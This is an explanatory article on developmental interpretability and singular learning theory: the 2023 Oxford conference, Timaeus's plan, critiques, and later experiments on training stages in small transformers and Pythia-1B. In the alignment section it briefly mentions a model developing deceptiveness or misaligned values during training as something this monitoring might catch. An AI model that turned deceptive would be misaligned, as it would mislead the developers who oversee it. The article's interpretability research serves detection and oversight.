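# The 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference in Oxford and the Progress of Its Research Agenda

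## The theory behind developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability is an AI safety research programme for understanding neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. In November 2023, the founders of Timaeus, a research organisation then a few weeks old, and their collaborators held a week-long conference near Oxford on the programme and its mathematical basis, singular learning theory (SLT).

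A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of data. The trained network predicts well, but nobody wrote the procedure it follows, and good test results do not reveal that procedure. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, repeats a standard example of an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, but this became clear only when the coin was somewhere else.

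Mechanistic interpretability usually studies a network after it has been trained. Researchers look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and test each guess by removing or overwriting a component's output. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compare the result to a wiring diagram and note that people draw these diagrams by hand, for one task and one saved copy of the model at a time.

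*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the July 2023 document that set out the agenda, proposes following a neural network through training and explaining one structural change at a time. This approach is modeled on developmental biology, which explains an organism through the key steps that lead to it from an embryo. The analogy also offers hope that findings from one network will carry over to others, if networks share a common anatomy in the way that unique individual mice do. Naomi Saphra and others had already proposed studying a network's history, as the document acknowledges. Its new claim was that singular learning theory (SLT), which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed over some two decades for Bayesian statistics, could define a developmental step and provide tools for finding one.

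### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model is "regular". *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which ensures that even an infinitesimal change in the parameters affects the predictions. A model that fails either condition is singular.

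If a neuron passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes. This rescaling is possible for almost any setting of the weights, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. If the neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can also take any value without changing the output, but only while the outgoing weights stay at zero. This second kind of freedom varies between solutions. Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician whose ideas started the agenda, told Daniel Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that this variation is why SLT is interesting, since different ways of modelling the data leave different amounts and kinds of freedom in the parameters.

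### The local learning coefficient

The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible parameter settings. Pick a low point on it and ask how much of the surrounding parameter space has a loss within some small tolerance ε of the minimum. Call that volume V(ε). As the tolerance tightens, the volume shrinks like a power of it:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In some cases a logarithmic factor appears as well, which matters much less.

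If a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², both parameters are fully constrained. The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum matters, and raising u while lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The low-loss region is then a strip along a line, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 even though the model still has two parameters. If a model has a single parameter and its loss is u⁴, the loss is very flat near its minimum. The low-loss interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 reduces the disc's area to 1/10,000 of its original size, the strip's area to 1/100, and the interval's length to 1/10.

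A direction in parameter space along which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, λ. A flatter direction adds less, and one along which the loss stays constant adds nothing. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2, while a singular model can have a much lower value. In this sense, a lower λ means a simpler solution. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error is halved. They prove that a smooth change of coordinates does not change λ, whereas rescaling the weights can change older measures of how flat a minimum is.

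### Free energy and phase transitions

A Bayesian learner never settles on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings, and each new piece of data reweights that distribution into the posterior. To compare two regions of parameter space, Watanabe's theory uses their free energy F: minus the logarithm of the probability that the region's parameters, averaged over the prior, assign to the data. The region with the lower F holds more of the posterior. For large amounts of data, and leaving out smaller terms,

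F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points, L the loss per point at the region's best setting, and log the natural logarithm. The first term is the cost of fitting badly. The second comes from the shrinking volume above. After n data points only settings within about 1/n of the best loss remain plausible, they fill a volume of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

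Suppose solution A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, while solution B fits slightly better (L = 0.09) but is much more complex (λ = 10).

| Data points n | F of solution A | F of solution B | Lower F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 | B |

B's advantage in fit grows in proportion to n, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only as log n, so the posterior must eventually favor B. The switch is quick. Posterior weight is proportional to e^(−F), so the odds are about 32 to 1 in favor of A at 6,700 data points and about 37 to 1 in favor of B at 7,500. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calls such a jump of the posterior from one region to another a Bayesian phase transition. It gives exact values for a tiny network whose solutions look like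 regular polygons. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The hexagon's λ is higher because it pins down three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2.

The omitted terms are not always negligible. One of them reflects each region's prior probability, and Murfet told Filan that it was "not insignificant" in the polygon network at the sample sizes they had used. A term like that would move the switch in the example away from 7,100.

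### From amounts of data to steps of training

In the formula, n counts data points, not SGD steps. A Bayesian learner with 1,000 data points and one with 10,000 have different posteriors, whereas an SGD run is a single path through parameter space. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledges this gap and notes that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. It nonetheless conjectures that most of the sudden changes seen during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both Bayesian learning and SGD. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that each "dynamical transition", a sudden change during training, has a Bayesian phase transition underlying it.

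In 2024 Murfet still called the move from data to training "not a theoretically justified step", and in September 2026 Levine listed it as a central open question. Even stating the problem takes care, because the definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, and during a plateau in training the network may instead be near a saddle, a point from which some directions still lead downhill.

Larsson (2026) makes some progress on the mathematics. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies an idealised SGD, with equal noise in all directions, that starts on the set of zero-loss parameters and stays near it. Larsson derives a candidate for its long-run motion, which runs strongly toward more singular solutions, those with lower λ. He does not prove that the process converges to this candidate, and his method needs a smoother loss than many common networks have.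 The result also concerns drift among equally good solutions. The agenda's central transitions go in the opposite direction, from a simple solution to a more complex one that fits better, so for those the conjecture has to rest on experiments.

### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of λ are known for few models because computing them requires difficult algebraic geometry. Lau and colleagues made the experiments possible in August 2023 by introducing an estimator of λ, which they published at the statistics conference AISTATS in 2025.

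1. Take the trained parameters and record their loss.
2. From there, make many small noisy moves. Each combines a gradient step on a random batch of data, a weak pull back toward the starting point, and random noise. The technique is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
3. Throw away the early moves, during which the loss is still climbing, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply the rise by n / log n.

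With 10,000 data points the multiplier is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate near 10.9. Ji and colleagues compare the procedure to dropping marbles near the lowest point of a valley and noting the height at which each one stops. The scaling works because the sampler runs at a matching "temperature". At that temperature, if the pull is weak, a quadratic direction raises the average loss by (log n)/(2n), so it contributes 1/2 to the estimate after multiplication. A quartic direction contributes 1/4 and a free one 0, as in the small cases above.

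The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's step size. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large inflate the estimate or make the computation diverge. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler finds a better solution than the one it started from.

By the spring of 2024, Lau and Furman had checked estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) on deep linear networks, stacks of matrices for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived the true values. The estimates stayed accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters, which surprised Murfet, who had expected estimation to fail at that scale. No such check exists for language models, where Murfet said he trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute size. Spotting developmental steps depends on those changes. Lau and colleagues also trained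 an image classifier under different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy. The training loss could not be used to distinguish most of these runs because it had fallen to zero. The result is only a correlation, but it is a hint that λ has some bearing on SGD.

Very large models remain a problem. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The theory is about the immediate neighbourhood of the trained model, but an estimate made with these settings describes a wider region. Pulling the weights towards their trained values strongly enough to prevent this drowned out the information from the data.

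### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they usually predict well on new data. SLT seems to offer a reason. For a Bayesian learner whose model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error on new data is about λ/n, so for a given amount of data n, the error depends on λ rather than the number of parameters. Some enthusiasts took this as the answer. The organisers of the University of Amsterdam's workshop *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023) wrote that a low effective dimension explains why singular models generally do not overfit.

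In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, published in the month of the Oxford conference, Joar Skalse (2023) denied that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. A low λ means that many parameter settings give the same function, but it doesn't guarantee that the function is simple. His example was a learner of polynomials whose x⁴ coefficient is a single parameter, whose x³ coefficient is a product of two parameters, and so on down to the constant, which is a product of five. Given one data point, (1, 1), the natural guess is f(x) = 1, but by his calculation x⁴ has the lowest λ. Such a learner would favour needlessly complicated functions while meeting all of SLT's assumptions. He called the generalisation theorem a "Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good results only relative to the learner's built-in biases, which may suit the real world badly.

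Some commenters disputed the polynomial arithmetic, and Murfet, answering an earlier version of the example, was unsure which function had the lower λ, but he granted that some model of this kind must exist. Lau and colleagues later gave a clean example in an appendix written partly in response to Skalse. Their model has one parameter, w, and blends two functions with weights w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. In this model the identity function, which is very simple, has λ = 1/2 and a random lookup table has λ = 1/16, so Skalse was right on the narrow point.

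Other replies discussed whether real networks resemble such constructions. One commenter noted that the freedom in Skalse's polynomials is much the same everywhere, whereas in networks it depends on the solution. Another sketched why that should favour simplicity. If a network four neurons wide is learning data generated by a network three neurons wide, the spare neuron adds freedom and lowers λ. Skalse thought low λ and simplicity probably do go together in neural networks, but complained that this is an extra assumption that SLT does not prove. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does not ignore how parameters map to functions, because λ already depends on that map. He added that λ/n is a real result about generalisation, though not the one deep learning researchers usually want.

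Skalse also objected that the theorems hold in the limit of infinite data, where good generalisation is unsurprising. Murfet replied that only experiments can show how well the approximation works at realistic sizes, and that it had worked better than expected at small n. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, another critical post, gives a less optimistic view of large networks, where the error at finite data could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Although Skalse was the critic, he thought SGD was close enough to Bayesian sampling for the difference not to matter much, while Murfet saw a wider gap.

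Murfet's main reply split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, which he thought SLT comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He conceded that SLT gives no deep reason for this, and that he had met people at the group's earlier meeting in Berkeley who believed it did. Skalse added a note to his post saying that Murfet had clarified his point very well.

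Developmental interpretability can do without an explanation of generalisation, so the concession weakens it less than it might seem to. But the agenda relies on λ shifting when a network's internal structure changes, both in ordinary training and in the Bayesian ideal. Murfet told Skalse that, at least for now, he saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed, having said in his post that the theory might help there.

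## The Oxford conference and what its organisers expected

### From Berkeley to Oxford

The Oxford conference grew out of a two-week summit on SLT and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The summit ran from 19 June to 2 July 2023, first online and then in person in Berkeley, California. Its aims, as announced in *Singularities against the singularity*, were to teach SLT to alignment researchers, start collaborations and develop tools. The first week covered SLT, thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and catastrophe theory (the mathematics of sudden change), and the Topos Institute (2023), a mathematics research institute, arranged to stream the lectures. The second week was for research talks and the mathematics behind the tiny network with polygon-shaped solutions. In a keynote address, Watanabe described learning in modern networks as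 dominated by phase transitions.

On 12 July, ten days after the summit ended, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and Murfet published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which promised a follow-up meeting in November. The same four people sought money for a six-month project on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The call for applications to the November meeting came on 25 August, when van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) posted *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*

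Two smaller events came before the Oxford conference. The University of Amsterdam workshop of 18 to 21 September was mostly about the new LLC estimator, and its organisers expected to have time for only a brief look at developmental interpretability. A hackathon in Melbourne followed in early October.

The founders began planning Timaeus in June and announced it on 22 October, two weeks before the Oxford conference. Hoogland was executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet stayed at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus had a $142,000 grant from Manifund. It was named after the Plato dialogue that matches the elements of the world to regular solids, a theory the founders called wrong, though they liked the faith in mathematics behind it.

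Conferences were part of the organisation's strategy. The founders thought AI safety was short of senior researchers, and that SLT could attract established mathematicians and physicists who were new to the field. Hoogland also described the workshops as outreach in *38.2* (2024), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. The founders conceded that both the research and the outreach might speed up AI capabilities. They said they decided whether to publish each project rather than publishing by default.

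### The week at Wytham Abbey

The conference ran from 5 to 12 November 2023 at Wytham Abbey, a manor house just outside Oxford. Its four organisers had written the July document. Attendance was free, and the venue provided lodging, food and transport from Oxford, but participants paid their own way to Oxford unless the organisers could find some travel support.

Van Wingerden and colleagues promised a programme covering the basics of SLT and developmental interpretability, as well as the latest advances. It would use ideas from algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and physics, but participants did not need to have mastered all three. The organisers recommended preparing with *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Liam Carroll's introductory series, and the recorded Berkeley lectures. They also welcomed people who doubted the arguments for AI risk. Once the places had filled, they offered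 latecomers some of the talks online, or possibly a day's visit.

Timaeus briefly described the event in a February 2024 progress report. The conference brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. A two-day programme afterwards introduced senior researchers to long-term open problems in one subfield of the agenda.

There now seems to be no public record of who spoke at Oxford or what they presented, although the progress report had a link to the talks. Timaeus' *Latest News* page lists "The 2023 Oxford Conference" by title and date only, and none of the videos on that page is from the event. Several papers and posts on the agenda came out that autumn, but they may not have been presented at Wytham Abbey. The organisers had, however, published their expectations for the research in July.

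### The working hypothesis

Hoogland and his co-authors worked from the hypothesis that enough of what a network learns emerges in phase transitions for transitions to be a sound way of organising interpretability, though they did not believe that all of it does. They made testing this hypothesis an immediate priority.

The organisers had some evidence that sudden changes occur. Their favourite example was the induction head, a component of a language model that continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, induction heads help the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Catherine Olsson and others had found in 2022 that these heads form during a short window of training, when the model also gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The organisers also cited work on how the game-playing system AlphaZero acquired its knowledge of chess.

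They also argued that transitions should be easy to find and should look alike in different networks. Both arguments came from the physics of second-order phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it heats up. Near the critical temperature, some measurable quantities grow without limit, and very different materials behave in the same way. But a co-author of the polygon paper acknowledged in the comments on the Timaeus announcement that SLT's transitions are first-order, at least those that occur as data accumulate. A first-order transition, such as water boiling, is a jump between two competing states. A jump can also be easy to spot, but it does not generally bring the unlimited growth or the shared behaviour that the July arguments relied on.

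### A complaint about the term

That exchange began when a commenter asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur during the training of networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves are flat, then steep, then flat again. The commenter thought this S shape probably had nothing to do with phase transitions as physicists define them, and that a simpler mechanism could explain induction heads.

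The simpler mechanism is that several parts of a network have to work together before any of them is useful. Suppose the loss is (1 − ab)², with weights a and b. If both start at 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to each is only about 0.02, because increasing one weight barely changes ab while the other is tiny. When both have reached 0.5, the slope is 0.75. Progress therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as ab approaches 1 and the slope returns to zero.

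The co-author replied that this counts as a dynamical transition, in which SGD is influenced first by one critical point (a place where the loss is level in every direction) and then by another. Whether there is a Bayesian transition behind it is a separate question. With enough data, the only real requirement for one is that the LLC be higher at the second point than at the first. If solution B in the earlier example had been simpler than A as well as a better fit, it would have dominated from the start and there would have been no switch. Researchers can therefore look for evidence of a Bayesian transition by comparing LLC estimates at the two points.

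The commenter accepted the distinction but wished that people who write "phase transition" would say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise, especially when they cite other people's work. The complaint was fair, because the July document listed sudden changes from several papers as phase transitions when its authors had checked the link to SLT only in the polygon network, though they did present the wider link as a conjecture. The co-author agreed that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but thought "we can be reasonably confident they exist", and cited a study of networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) as further evidence.

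### The plan

The authors divided the near-term work into two phases. Phase 1 was six months of "sanity checks", in which they would collect examples of transitions and analyse them with existing tools. They would finish with the polygon network, then do a similar analysis of induction heads. After that they would take a range of models, from image models to models of computer code, that were already known to contain circuits. For each of these they planned to:

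1. Detect transitions during training, using the loss, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation (a second quantity from Watanabe's theory, which reflects how much the loss on individual data points varies across the posterior), and save checkpoints, copies of the model at those moments.
2. Try to sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones. In catastrophe theory, control variables change smoothly and state variables respond, sometimes with a jump.
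3. Apply mechanistic interpretability to the checkpoints.
4. Compare the results with the structures in the finished model.

The last step mattered most for the hypothesis, because transitions that accounted for only a few of the circuits in the finished model would be a poor guide to the rest. The researchers wanted to submit their results as papers to conferences or journals, and said that after six months they should have a clear idea of "whether developmental interpretability has legs". They did not say how many circuits would have to form in transitions for the answer to be yes. The funding proposal on Manifund added to the planned outputs a confidential assessment of whether the work might advance AI capabilities.

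Phase 2 was much vaguer. The authors planned to develop new theoretical and experimental measures that would give more detailed information about the structure that forms in a transition, but they admitted that they did not yet know how.

Saphra had earlier proposed repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. Hoogland said in the comments that Phase 1 would include a good deal of this, to establish whether the transitions existed as expected. By February 2024, Timaeus considered the basic premises validated.

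### What it was supposed to do for alignment

The modest goal was to detect when a network's structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits with the existing structure. Developers could then run safety tests and interpretability tools at the right moments and on the right parts of the model, so safety work would take fewer resources. In the ideal case, they could prevent a model from developing deceptiveness or misaligned values, or abort the training run if they saw this happening.

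The research agenda also had a much more ambitious goal, which was to read a trained network as a program. In one branch of logic, a program can be identified with the record of the steps that built it. Similarly, the network's history of transitions would supply the form of the program, and less universal, more perceptual knowledge would supply the content.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the case for the agenda was stronger than its proponents had claimed. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so people watching it can see where its behaviour is heading and have plenty of time to react. Because extrapolation fails at a transition, he concluded that transitions matter most for safety. His argument is easier to defend than the working hypothesis because it doesn't require most of a network's structure to form in transitions. But it assumes that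 transitions are sudden during training, which a shift of the Bayesian posterior as data accumulate doesn't guarantee.

Aborting a run also depends on how early the warning comes. Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could see what a network was about to learn before the transition. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that in the polygon network the learning coefficient had given an earlier sign that one was under way. He did not know whether the sign would come early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. He guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the structure, in which case researchers would not have to replay the training that led up to it.

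Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, later reviewed the document and called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but she was not convinced that transitions should be at its centre. She wanted more weight on explaining generalisation, since developers need to know that what they teach a model will carry over to new situations. She thought the theory still did not explain how Bayesian learning relates to SGD, or what is special about neural networks. Murfet had conceded the latter gap to Skalse.

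### Four ways to fail

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* also contains a list of ways in which the agenda could turn out to be wrong.

Transitions might be too rare. Induction heads might form in a transition while almost everything else develops gradually, with no distinct moment to look for. In October Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew was a version of this, that transitions exist but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment work. Testing this is hard because a transition may not show up in simple measurements such as the loss.

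Phase transitions might instead be too frequent, occurring almost constantly in some part of the network, with no good way to decide which ones deserve attention. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a paper by Eric Michaud and others that the authors cited, suggests how this could happen. In that model, a network learns many separate skills, each in its own small jump, and the jumps add up to a smooth loss curve.

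Transitions might also be so large that each one changed most of the network, and researchers would then have to interpret the whole thing again every time. The authors thought the existing evidence was against this. Models can learn well even when training can move their parameters in only a few directions, and a classifier with ten categories tends to learn within a slowly changing ten-dimensional subspace. But a single direction in parameter space can involve every weight, so these results don't show that changes are confined to a small part of the network. Pruning is more direct evidence, because engineers can delete many of a network's weights with little harm to its performance.

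Finally, the structures might be too isolated from one another. Researchers might learn exactly how induction heads and a bracket-matching circuit form, and still be unable to combine the two accounts into a quantitative understanding of the finished model.

A commenter on the Timaeus announcement raised the worry about frequency again, suspecting that a detector of transitions would be "firing all the time". Murfet thought it was too early to know how many transitions occur in training a large language model, but expected them to range widely in size. The formation of induction heads was an example of a large one. A small one might occur each time a network packed another feature into a space it already used for others, as toy models do. He compared studying small transitions to probing matter at very short distances, which takes high energies and sophisticated instruments. He expected researchers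 to start with the large transitions and work down as their tools improved, without being overwhelmed by the small ones, which are so hard to detect.

That answers the worry about too many alarms, but small transitions could still be dangerous. Murfet himself raised the possibility that there are a few large transitions anyone can find without new theory, while the ones that matter for alignment are all so much smaller that studying them would take a great deal of computing power or far more sophisticated ideas.

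## Testing whether networks develop in stages

### Polygons, sampled and trained

The July 2023 plan began with the polygon network. Chen and colleagues published their results in October, a month before the Oxford conference. Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each input's weights form an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the arrows' tips are the corners of a regular polygon. A network whose polygon is a pentagon can reconstruct only five of the inputs.

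For the Bayesian half of the study, they drew samples from the posterior at different amounts of data, with ten datasets for each amount, and counted the corners of the polygon in each sample. The free energy formula predicted that hexagons would overtake pentagons at about 600 data points, and in the samples they did so between 600 and 700.

For the other half, Chen and colleagues trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points, starting close to a square so that it would pass through several solutions. They also started 400 runs from posterior samples. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values belonging to known solutions, then dropped to the next level, and the estimated LLC jumped with each drop. They called this pattern "opposing staircases".

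The Bayesian and SGD results don't match completely. The switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest of the Bayesian transitions, never appeared under SGD. It may just be very unlikely at any one step. In general, a long distance or a region of high loss between two solutions can also obstruct a training run, but not the posterior. Most of the transitions that appeared under SGD were from one variety of square to another. By the team's calculations, all but two of them had a Bayesian counterpart, and those two were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both kinds of learning pass through the same solutions, from simple to complex, but weaker evidence that they make the same transitions between them.

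### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (February 2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues moved on to transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. They studied two. The first was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Olsson and others had studied induction heads in models of this design. The second had 50,000 parameters and did regression. Each sequence gave it pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and it had to predict the next output.

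A language model's loss doesn't fall in clear steps as the polygon network's does. The researchers therefore estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve slightly and looked for plateaus, where it briefly stopped rising or falling. They treated each plateau as the boundary between two stages, then used other measurements to look for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each stage. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

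| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed, which look back one token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
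| LM5 | 17,000 onward | The researchers found no significant change |

One half of a circuit forms in LM3 and the other half in LM4. In the "Mrs Dalloway" example, a previous-token head in the first layer records that "Dalloway" came after "Mrs", and an induction head in the second layer uses that record when "Mrs" comes up again. These heads had started to work together during LM2, before the model's output or the heads' attention patterns had measurably changed.

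Many of these boundaries don't show up in the loss, because it is an average over all kinds of text and a gain on one pattern is easily hidden by the overall decline. The LLC, however, can fall while predictions improve. In the language model, it rose during LM2, fell during LM3 and rose again during LM4, so both ends of LM3 are easy to see.

The regression model also had five stages. It first learned to predict zero whatever the examples, which is the best guess for a model that ignores them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to infer the rule from the examples. Over the next two stages, until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. The researchers could not identify any change in the last stage, as with LM5. More familiar measures of curvature did not clearly show the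 boundaries between stages. Both models went through similar stages when trained again from other random starting points.

The LLC fell in three of the ten stages (LM3 and the two long stages in the regression model), although a Bayesian transition normally raises it. Hoogland and colleagues suspected that shrinking weights explained part of the fall in the regression model, because the output then stops depending on many other parameters. They were less sure about LM3, and called a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

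They presented the two models as case studies and did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, or the reverse. They applied the estimator throughout training, not only at minima of the loss. They also chose the other measurements by hand, partly because earlier work had led them to expect induction heads, so they could easily have missed structures that nobody had described yet.

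### From phase transitions to developmental stages

In its progress report of the same month, Timaeus said the newly found transitions were consistent with Bayesian ones but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps". LM4, for example, took 8,500 steps, and the fourth stage of the regression model took 194,000. Timaeus therefore began to speak of "developmental stages", as biologists do. It predicted that enough of the important structure forms in such stages for the agenda to be viable, but not that all structure does.

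The word "enough" had also been in the July document, so the change was that a transition no longer had to be sudden. There is a good case for calling this a refinement, since SLT had never specified how many training steps a transition should take. Looking for plateaus in the LLC also found stages that a search for sudden drops in the loss would have missed.

But Wentworth's argument that transitions matter for safety had depended on their being sudden. If a change is spread over thousands of steps, people have less reason to watch for that kind of change in particular. The new version of the hypothesis is also harder to refute, because almost any uneven curve has plateaus, and a stage such as LM5 counts even if nobody finds anything happening in it. Nobody had measured how much of either transformer's structure formed during the stages. On balance, the hypothesis became more accurate but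 weaker. The claim that the stages were consistent with Bayesian transitions also looks too strong, since the LLC fell in three of them.

To close the gap between SLT and SGD, Kosoy's review of the agenda suggested extending the theory to SGD itself, or to a sampling method that approaches the Bayesian answer if it runs for long enough, since no computer can carry out ideal Bayesian inference for a large network. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the method takes, much as λ determines how much data a learner needs. Such an extension would provide the missing prediction of when stages occur, measured in training steps.

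Kosoy had another reason for wanting the agenda to focus on generalisation rather than transitions. If the laws of generalisation turned out to be universal, they would also apply to how people learn, and so might help in inferring human values from human behaviour. The 2024 results neither depended on the theory of generalisation nor advanced it much.

### Following single attention heads

An LLC for the whole model can show when something changes, but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. They estimated the LLC of one head by letting the sampler move only that head's weights. To see how much a head matters for one kind of text, such as computer code, they measured the loss on that text instead of on the training data. They used the same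 sort of two-layer language model as before.

The curves for the sixteen heads started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the types the researchers had assigned by studying what each head does. In the second layer, the heads with low values followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with higher values had memorised more "multigrams", which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them.

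Two induction heads ended training with nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and tested this by disabling each head in turn. Without the head with the higher value on code, the model did worst on repeated patterns full of punctuation and special characters. The examples it did worst on without the other head were less syntactic. This is better evidence than matching a curve to a known event, because the measurement came first and an independent method then confirmed the prediction.

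Using the same approach, the researchers found a circuit that nobody had described. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can produce only simple multigrams. From LM3 onward, the multigram heads in the first layer became less important for these simple patterns. The researchers guessed that these heads were handling fewer patterns so that they could pass information to the second layer.

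The researchers tested this hypothesis on a second-layer head that closes brackets. They overwrote the signal it receives from the first-layer multigram heads and left the rest of the network intact. This raised the loss on nested punctuation, such as a quotation inside parentheses, starting at the point in training when they expected the heads to change function. The effect on simple parentheses was small by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly the later heads read from the earlier ones also rose during LM4.

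Wang and colleagues trusted the ordering of the heads' values more than the values themselves. Their model was also tiny and lacked the feed-forward blocks found in normal language models.

### Transitions in the expected direction

Two later studies found the move from simple to complex that the theory describes. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained models with 2.65 million parameters on regression tasks drawn from a fixed set of 1 to 32,768 hidden rules, or in one case from an unlimited supply. With an intermediate number of rules, a model first approached ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, and later specialised in the rules it had seen. Its predictions for new rules then got worse. The general solution is simpler but slightly less accurate on the training rules, and memorisation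 became more complex, as estimated by the LLC, as the number of rules grew. These results fit a trade-off in which accuracy gradually comes to matter more than simplicity. This trade-off also explains why a good general solution can appear and then fade, which a preference for simplicity or accuracy alone does not.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally, replaces the loss. Then they trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the others. The agent first wandered up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went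 straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose. But the proof is about a Bayesian learner, so here too the link to SGD is an experimental finding in a small setting.

### A billion parameters

Until early 2025, it was unclear whether these techniques would work on large models. Timaeus then reported that it had estimated LLCs in models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of separate sampler runs were often enough for consistent results. The group had also made the sampler less sensitive to its settings by borrowing from training methods that adjust the step size for each weight. It did not claim to have shown that the techniques would work at hundreds of billions of parameters or make AI safer. Consistent results also do not establish that the estimates are accurate, since a biased measurement can repeat the same error.

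A stricter test needs a circuit that researchers have identified without using the LLC. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues identified the circuit that chooses the right closing bracket in Pythia-1B, which has 154 publicly released training checkpoints. They disabled components and overwrote their outputs, and traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing the signals that track open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size had almost no effect.

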